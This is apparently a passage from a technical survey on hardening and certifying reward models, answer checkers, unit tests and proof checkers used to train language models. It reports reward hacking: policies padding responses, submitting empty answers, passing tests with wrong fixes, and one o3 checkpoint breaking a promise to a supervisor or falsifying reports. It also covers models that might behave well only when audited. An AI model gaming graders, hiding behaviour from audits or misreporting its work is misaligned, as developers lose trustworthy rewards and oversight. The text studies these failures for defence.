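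For each reward model, the researchers choose the three or four kinds of flaw that it handles worst. They find the training pairs that fool the model and average the difference in features between the flawed and good responses. This gives one direction for each kind of flaw. If $P$ is the projection onto the space that these directions span, the new head is

$$w' = w - \alpha P w.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the edit guarantees that moving a response's features within that space leaves its score exactly unchanged. The guarantee does not cover the flaw itself, because a flawed response can also differ from a good one in other directions. The researchers chose values of $\alpha$ from 1.1 to 2.5, which make the head penalise what it used to reward. For example, a step within the space that used to add 0.4 to the score subtracts 0.2 at $\alpha = 1.5$.

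Liu and colleagues report that the edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. Averaging their results for the individual models gives larger figures, 24.0 and 16.6. On the other flaws, accuracy rose for five models and fell by up to 1.9 points for three. They did not train a policy against the edited models. Such training could still search for reward in other directions, because the edit covers at most four in a space of a thousand or more dimensions.

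### Checking answers by rule

If a task has a known answer, a program can check a response against it. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based programs on four mathematics datasets. Over 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. For example, a program may fail to recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer.

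The problem is worse outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general-science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Such errors also affect stronger policies more, because they solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

When a checker wrongly rejects an answer, the policy loses a reward but usually doesn't learn a way to exploit the checker. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, repairing these errors raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Policies can also learn to avoid wrongful rejections. One policy learned to answer in Chinese when a checker rejected its answers in English.

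High precision does not guarantee a low false-positive rate, because precision also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a policy answers 80% of questions correctly, and the checker accepts 86% of the correct answers. If the checker's precision is 99%, it accepts about 3.5% of the wrong answers. For a policy that is right only 10% of the time, the same error rates give a precision of 73%. The 99% figure comes from a strong model's answers and may not hold for a weaker one.

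Rule-based checkers can also contain exploitable bugs. One accepted any answer that was off by one if the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A developer can see a bug like this in the code and remove it, unlike a weakness spread across billions of parameters.

A language model can accept correct answers that the rules wrongly reject. In Huang and colleagues' hybrid design, the rules check each answer first and a model rechecks the rejected ones. Some hybrids improved the trained policy by more than 3 points over rules alone. But the rules reject nearly all wrong answers, so nearly all of them still reach the model, and putting the rules first does very little to reduce the model's attack surface.

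Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to verify answers. It was more accurate than off-the-shelf models on ordinary responses but easier to hack. When a policy was trained against it, the policy's reward began to diverge from a stronger check at around step 450. Verifiers that write out their reasoning were more vulnerable to simple tricks, such as empty characters or garbled text, than verifiers that classify answers directly.

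### Running programs against tests

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so they establish only that the program works on those inputs. A program can pass ten tests by storing the ten expected outputs, without solving the problem.

Gupta and Joshi collect audits that show how much a test suite can miss. When researchers gave the HumanEval programming problems 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. For MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the extended tests also had errors.

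A deliberate attacker finds more gaps in the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could revise its attempts. On tasks from R2E-Gym, a training environment for coding agents, the success rate was at least 25%.

Developers can repair these suites by adding tests, but the new tests need checking too. Of the tests that language models wrote for this purpose, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution. Running each proposed test before accepting it worked better, and one such procedure repaired nine of 11 vulnerable tasks for $3.60. Developers can also concentrate on the worst suites. In an MBPP audit that sampled 16 programs per task, repairing 18 suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

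A check can be free of bugs and still test the wrong thing. In one logic benchmark, models were supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether their answers gave the right label for each example. On up to 74% of hard tasks, one model trained with such rewards listed the labels instead of finding a rule. A stricter check that tested the structure of the answer almost eliminated the gap between the reward and real performance.

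### Proofs and the problems they are meant to solve

Among checkable rewards, formal proof checking gives the strongest guarantee. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. If the kernel is sound, no policy can earn reward by submitting an invalid proof, however long it searches. This guarantee does not depend on a perturbation set or on assumptions about the policy's distribution.

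But the kernel verifies only the formal statement, and someone has to translate the problem into that statement. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. A translator who writes $a - b + b = a$ for all natural numbers has written a false statement, because $3 - 5 + 5$ equals 5. The opposite mistake is to include contradictory assumptions, which allow a valid proof of any conclusion.

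Such mistakes are common even in published benchmarks. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which they proved mechanically. Some statements were trivially true and some evaluation programs had loopholes, which made scores too high. Other statements could not be proved, which made scores too low.

If a model does the translation during training, the translation becomes part of the attack surface. *JURY-RL*, a system in Gupta and Joshi's survey, takes the policy's most common answer to a problem, translates the claim that the answer is correct into Lean, and rewards the answer only if it finds a proof. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong (84.5% precision). A sound kernel does not accept invalid proofs, so these errors probably came from the translation. Even so, training with this reward was nearly as effective as training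 with the correct answers. One model averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks with this reward and 35.56 with the correct answers.

### Choosing between hardening and checking

Checks can prove more than hardening can, but they apply to fewer tasks.

| Method | Proved | Only tested | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Nothing | Resistance to the attacks tried | Any task with preference data |
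| Penalty on batch averages | Nothing | Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses | Any task with preference data |
| Reward-head editing | At $\alpha = 1$, the score ignores the chosen feature directions | Whether those directions capture the flaw | Tasks with known examples of the flaw |
| Answer rules | The extracted answer satisfies the rules | Whether the rules, extraction and answer key are right | Questions with short, known answers |
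| Unit tests | The program passes the given tests | Its behaviour on other inputs | Code that can run in isolation |
| Proof checker | The formal statement is true | Whether the statement expresses the intended problem | Mathematics and software with formal specifications |

No program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful, so of the two routes, only hardening is available there. Many other tasks are partly checkable. For example, a coding assistant's program should pass its tests but also be readable. A developer can add the two rewards so that the stronger guarantee still holds. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and a reward model adds between 0 and 0.5 for readability. A failing program then scores at most 0.5 and a passing one at least 1, so a failing program can't outscore a passing one, whatever the reward model's weaknesses.

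This guarantee does not help if every program in a group fails. The readability score alone then determines which programs have a positive advantage, so training can reinforce a failing program that exploits the reward model. Groups like this are most common on hard problems, where Lyu and colleagues also found the most exploitation. The developer can prevent this by counting the readability score only when the program passes. Every program in an all-failing group then has an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

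## What certificates leave open when the adversary adapts

For tasks that no program can check, a developer who wants a guarantee has to certify a learned grader. But training can move the policy toward high-reward responses outside the certificate's perturbation set, or toward a response whose inflated score is certified.

### Stability without correctness

A certified radius is a distance within which the proof guarantees only that the decision stays the same. Cullen and colleagues argue that researchers often misdescribe it as a distance within which no adversarial example exists, meaning no input altered to cause a mistake. The two descriptions match if the original decision is correct. Researchers can check this on a labelled benchmark, but a system in use has no labels to check against.

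An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, which then protects the mistake.

Cullen and colleagues' constant classifier always assigns its predicted class a probability of 0.75. With two classes, the Gaussian smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$, or about $0.67\sigma$. If half of the inputs belong to each class, the classifier is wrong half the time, and its wrong predictions have the same radius as its correct ones.

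A grader can have this problem without being constant. Suppose a reward model always prefers the longer of two responses, and it compares one of 300 tokens with one of 200. No set of 99 edits to the shorter response can make it win, so the preference has a certified radius of 99 edits, far more than smoothing achieves on real tasks. But the longer response may be mostly padding. A policy trained against this grader would learn to write longer responses, and the certified radius of its wins would grow.

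Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend giving access only to people the developer trusts. A policy in training can benefit from the radii without seeing them. SignCert-PO gives more weight to responses with larger radii, and a developer might reward only certified verdicts. Either choice makes the radius part of what the policy optimises. Chen and colleagues certified larger radii for requests they had repeated several times, so a policy rewarded for certifiable text might learn to repeat itself.

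### What a radius is still good for

Certificates are more informative when a developer combines them with labels, because the number of certified decisions that are also correct is a lower bound on worst-case robustness. Attacks alone can't provide this bound.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate rules out a whole family of attacks if the attacker stays within the perturbation set. They consider the objection that even partial protection improves security, and reply that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other protections. This is a fair criticism of how researchers present certificates, but a weaker one of the certificates themselves, since a developer can state the perturbation set alongside the result.

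A certificate's coverage also depends on how it measures change. A certified radius of 0.4 for a reward head covers changes to its weights with a Euclidean length of up to 0.4. If the head has 2,048 weights and each is off by 0.01, the change has length 0.45, so the certificate does not cover it. Cullen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for attackers who measure distance differently from the defender.

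Radii may also help to rank responses by risk. Ono and colleagues generated eight summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts, sorted the summaries into ten groups by radius, and checked whether each summary's advantage had the same sign under the reward model and the gold model. The signs matched more often for summaries with larger radii. A developer with a limited budget for human review could reasonably start with the responses that have the smallest radii.

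This evidence comes from the policy before reinforcement learning. Ono and colleagues also tracked the radii during training, but there they tested whether the radii predicted stability under random noise, not agreement with the gold model. Part of the agreement probably arises because a response that scores close to the group average has a small radius, and even a good grader will often put such a response on the wrong side of the average.

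Ranking by radius could fail for a successful exploit because the exploit beats the other responses by a wide margin. Its radius is small only if its features are also unusual, as they were by design in Ono and colleagues' toy problem. Cullen and colleagues regard ranking by radius as a heuristic with no theoretical backing. They think the only reliable information a developer can act on is that an input has no certificate.

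### Covering every response

Since a certificate covers only the close neighbours of one response, a developer might hope to certify enough responses in advance for their neighbourhoods to cover everything a policy could write. Take responses of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a certified radius of two substitutions. The number of responses within two substitutions of a given one is

$$1 + 100\times 49{,}999 + \binom{100}{2}\times 49{,}999^2 \approx 1.2\times 10^{13}.$$

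There are $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, possible responses. Covering them all would take at least about $10^{457}$ certified responses, even if their neighbourhoods never overlapped.

A larger radius does not make this practical. The minimum falls below a million only when the radius reaches 98 of the 100 tokens, where it is about 500,000. A grader with that radius would give the same verdict even if someone replaced almost the entire response, so its verdict would barely depend on what the policy wrote.

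Most of the $10^{470}$ responses are gibberish, but covering only the likely ones would still take very many certified responses. Suppose that, at each step, the policy in effect chooses between two equally likely tokens. It then has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, likely responses to a prompt. Covering them would take at least $10^{17}$ certified responses, even if every neighbour of a certified response were also likely. The real number would be much higher, because most random substitutions produce nonsense.

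A very predictable policy might have only a million likely responses to a prompt. A developer who could check that many would not need certified radii, because they could compare the grader's score for each response with the gold reward.

Training also changes which responses are likely. Suppose a developer has checked a set of responses that contains 99.9% of the original policy's probability. Best-of-1,000 sampling could still return a response outside this set up to 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless something else, such as a bound on coverage, restricts the policy. Checking the likely responses therefore protects the developer only while the optimiser stays close to the original policy.

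A better way to shrink the problem is to limit the grader's input. Every answer in the AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a grader that receives only the extracted answer has 1,000 possible inputs per problem, and a developer can test them all. Whatever else the policy writes, it can affect the verdict only through the extracted number. This approach requires reliable extraction software, and it prevents the grader from rewarding good reasoning.

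### Certifying every response in a training run

When the grader has to read the full text, the developer can instead certify each response as the policy writes it. This removes the covering problem but requires a certificate for every graded response, and a run of the size Lyu and colleagues used produces 76,800 of them.

At the usual error rate of 1% per certificate, up to 768 of the 76,800 certificates could be false on average. To limit the chance of even one false certificate to 1%, the developer can divide that 1% equally among the responses:

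$$\alpha = \frac{0.01}{76{,}800} \approx 1.3\times10^{-7}.$$

Suppose the certificate needs to show that the grader accepts at least 99% of a response's noisy copies. If the true rate were below 99%, the chance that $n$ copies all passed would be below $0.99^n$. This has to be no more than $\alpha$, so

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\ln(1/0.99)} \approx 1{,}577.5.$$

Each response needs at least 1,578 evaluations, and the whole run needs about 121 million. With 95% deletion noise, a 99% acceptance rate certifies robustness to 13 edits.

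A single certificate with a 1% error rate would take 459 evaluations, so protecting the whole run takes only 3.4 times as many evaluations per response. That number grows only logarithmically with the number of responses. A run with four times as many responses (307,200) would need 1,716 evaluations for each.

At the speeds that *AdaptDel* reports for the small RoBERTa model, 121 million evaluations would still take roughly 13 to 27 hours on one A100 graphics processor. A reward model with billions of parameters would take far longer. The minimum sample also suffices only if the grader accepts every copy in it. If the grader accepts 99.9% of a response's noisy copies, all 1,578 will pass only about 21% of the time, so in practice the developer would need a larger sample, which would allow for a few rejections.

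For best-of-N, the developer can certify just the winner instead of every candidate. With 16 candidates, this takes 459 evaluations after the selection, while certifying all 16 with the same overall error rate would take 11,760. The developer has to draw new noise for the winner, because it may have won through a lucky draw during the selection.

### Why fresh noise defeats adaptive choices

A policy's responses are not independent of one another, because it produces them after many rounds of feedback from the grader. This dependence does not invalidate these certificates if the developer draws fresh noise for each response after the policy has finished writing it, though it would invalidate many statistical tests.

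Let $H_t$ be everything that has happened up to and including the writing of response $t$. Given $H_t$, the response is fixed and its noise is still random, so the chance of a false certificate is at most $\alpha$, however the policy chose the response. Adding these chances over all $T$ responses gives

$$\Pr(\text{any false certificate}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{certificate } t \text{ is false}\mid H_t)\big] \;\le\; T\alpha = 0.01.$$

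The argument does not need the responses to be independent, and it allows the policy to know every earlier grade and noise pattern.

The argument fails if the developer reuses noise. Suppose the grader accepts only 90% of a response's possible noisy copies. The chance that 1,578 fresh copies all pass is $0.9^{1578}$, or less than one in $10^{72}$. But if the developer uses the same 1,578 deletion patterns throughout training, the policy can learn to write responses that pass on those patterns and fail on others. The certificates would then describe the grader's behaviour on those patterns, not over the whole noise distribution.

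An agent that can read or predict the random seed has the same advantage. Cullen and colleagues point to attacks on differential privacy that exploit floating-point rounding and software side channels. A developer therefore has to secure the implementation as well as prove the guarantee.

### Weaknesses that randomness hides

Noise can also make a grader look more robust than it is. Chen and colleagues attacked three chat models with 50 harmful requests, adding 20 tokens found by an automated search that had full access to the model and defence. They counted an attack as resisted if the response contained a standard refusal phrase. With four defences that used no randomness, the models resisted no attacks in 11 of the 12 model-defence pairs and 2% in the other. With three randomised defences, they resisted 62% to 88%.

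They then certified safety detectors that used the same kinds of noise. The table compares the two sets of results for Llama-3-8B. The certified radii come from the experiment with a padded ending, and the two token-based methods used 25% noise in both tests.

| Noise | Attacks resisted by the chat model | Average certified radius of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of tokens | 82% | 6.41 token substitutions |
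| Masking of tokens | 80% | 6.57 token substitutions |
| Random replacement of characters | 64% | 5.26 character substitutions |

One column counts a chat model's refusals, while the other reports certificates for a detector's decision. The attack also added 20 tokens, so the certificates, which cover only about five or six substitutions, neither confirm nor contradict the 82%.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the high figures mostly reflect the attack's weakness. They would expect a real detector to have little robustness to twenty added tokens, which are enough to change what a request means. They think the randomness obstructs the search, which then misses many successful attacks.

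Suppose an edit raises the chance that a noisy grader accepts a response from 50% to 52%. A searcher has to test about 5,000 noisy copies of each version to detect that difference at two standard deviations. A search that tests only a few copies will often discard the better version, even though the grader's weakness is still there.

Reinforcement learning can get around this obstacle without identifying the better version in any one comparison. It combines many thousands of noisy grades, so a pattern with a slightly higher average reward can gradually become more common. Noise provides lasting protection only if it changes the average score, for instance by making an exploit earn less than an honest answer. A developer should therefore test a smoothed grader with a long training run as well as a search for bad inputs.

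One training run may not be enough, however. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a policy on mathematics problems against the same judge with ten random seeds. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty responses that the judge accepted. A developer who tried only one seed would have had an even chance of seeing no problem.

The same researchers retrained the judge on the exploits they had found, which prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. When they searched again, they found new tokens that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi note that the test covered only one pairing of policy and judge.

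Defences without randomness can also look strong against an attacker who does not adapt. Chen and colleagues tested a filter for unusual-looking text on Llama-3-8B. Every attempt failed when they prepared the attack on the undefended model, but every attempt succeeded when they prepared it against the model and filter together.

### Policies that take their grader into account

Some policies exploit a grader blindly, but more capable ones may learn what a grader is and work out what it rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects behaviour. The paper defines reward-seeking as representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what it rewards.

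Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that is trying to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that is trying to do what its developers intend, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and academic papers, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses the grader's preferred style 90% of the time and the second uses that same style 20% of the time, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour.

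The opposing preferences matter because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might infer that users wanted the same thing and change its style to please them. The prompt also did not state the preferences, because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test.

The method was applied to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. During the run, the gap in the grader's favour grew against each of three opponents: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps between those three changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main coding tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

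The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), describes a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to complete its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. It did so 9% of the time when they described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

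Training a model to hack its rewards also made it more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. On one coding feature, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained both reward hackers and already judged that gpt-oss-120b had learned hacking more strongly.

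The two copies in each comparison differed only in their documents, so the 78-point difference in broken promises is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the late checkpoint's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about other models, because the trend comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The method also did not always work on models with known preferences, and one model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues warn that future models may notice an implanted belief and hide their response to it.

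A model may also have a motive that resembles reward-seeking but carries different risks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode and argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible.

### Which guarantees depend on motives

A proof that covers every edit of up to *r* tokens holds whether those edits come from chance, blind optimisation or a deliberate plan. The same is true of a certified advantage sign, a limit on the effect of corrupted labels, and a proof that Lean has checked. Bounds based on coverage also hold for any policy that stays within the stated distance of the reference policy. All these guarantees assume that the policy cannot tamper with the grader or the software that enforces their conditions.

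Some of the bounds also rely on assumptions about rare errors. A policy that searches for errors may be more likely to find a case where those assumptions fail, although its motives cannot make them false.

Forecasts based on past behaviour do depend on motives. Exposure, for example, uses the rate at which a policy produces a flawed pattern before training. If that rate is one in 100,000, the pattern will appear less than once on average in 76,800 responses, and training will probably never reinforce it. But a policy that works out what its grader accepts might deliberately try the pattern in 5% of its responses, or about 13 of the 256 in a step. The forecast would then be badly wrong, even though the grader's false-positive rate had not changed.

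Existing training data can have a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models were first trained on examples from another model, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Two of eight models without this initial training also learned to hack, but their true reward levelled off.

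If the policy can recognise a test, it may behave honestly on audited prompts and differently elsewhere, so even a large audit would reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. The developer can avoid this by waiting until the policy has written its responses and then choosing at random which to audit. Suppose the developer audits each of 76,800 responses with a probability of 1%. If 459 of them are overrated, the chance that the audit misses them all is $0.99^{459}$, just under 1%. An audit that finds none therefore shows, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 459 responses, or 0.6%, were overrated. As with fresh noise, this holds even if the policy adapts to avoid detection, because its responses cannot depend on which ones the developer will choose.

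The audit still needs a reliable gold reward. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained against judges that reason before deciding learned to write responses that the gold judge also overrated. These policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

Even a perfect grader could not determine a policy's motive from the responses it grades. If a reward-seeking policy and one that shares its developers' aims write the same responses, they receive the same rewards, so training does not favour either. The two policies may behave differently where no grader is present, and a certificate for the grader does not cover that behaviour.
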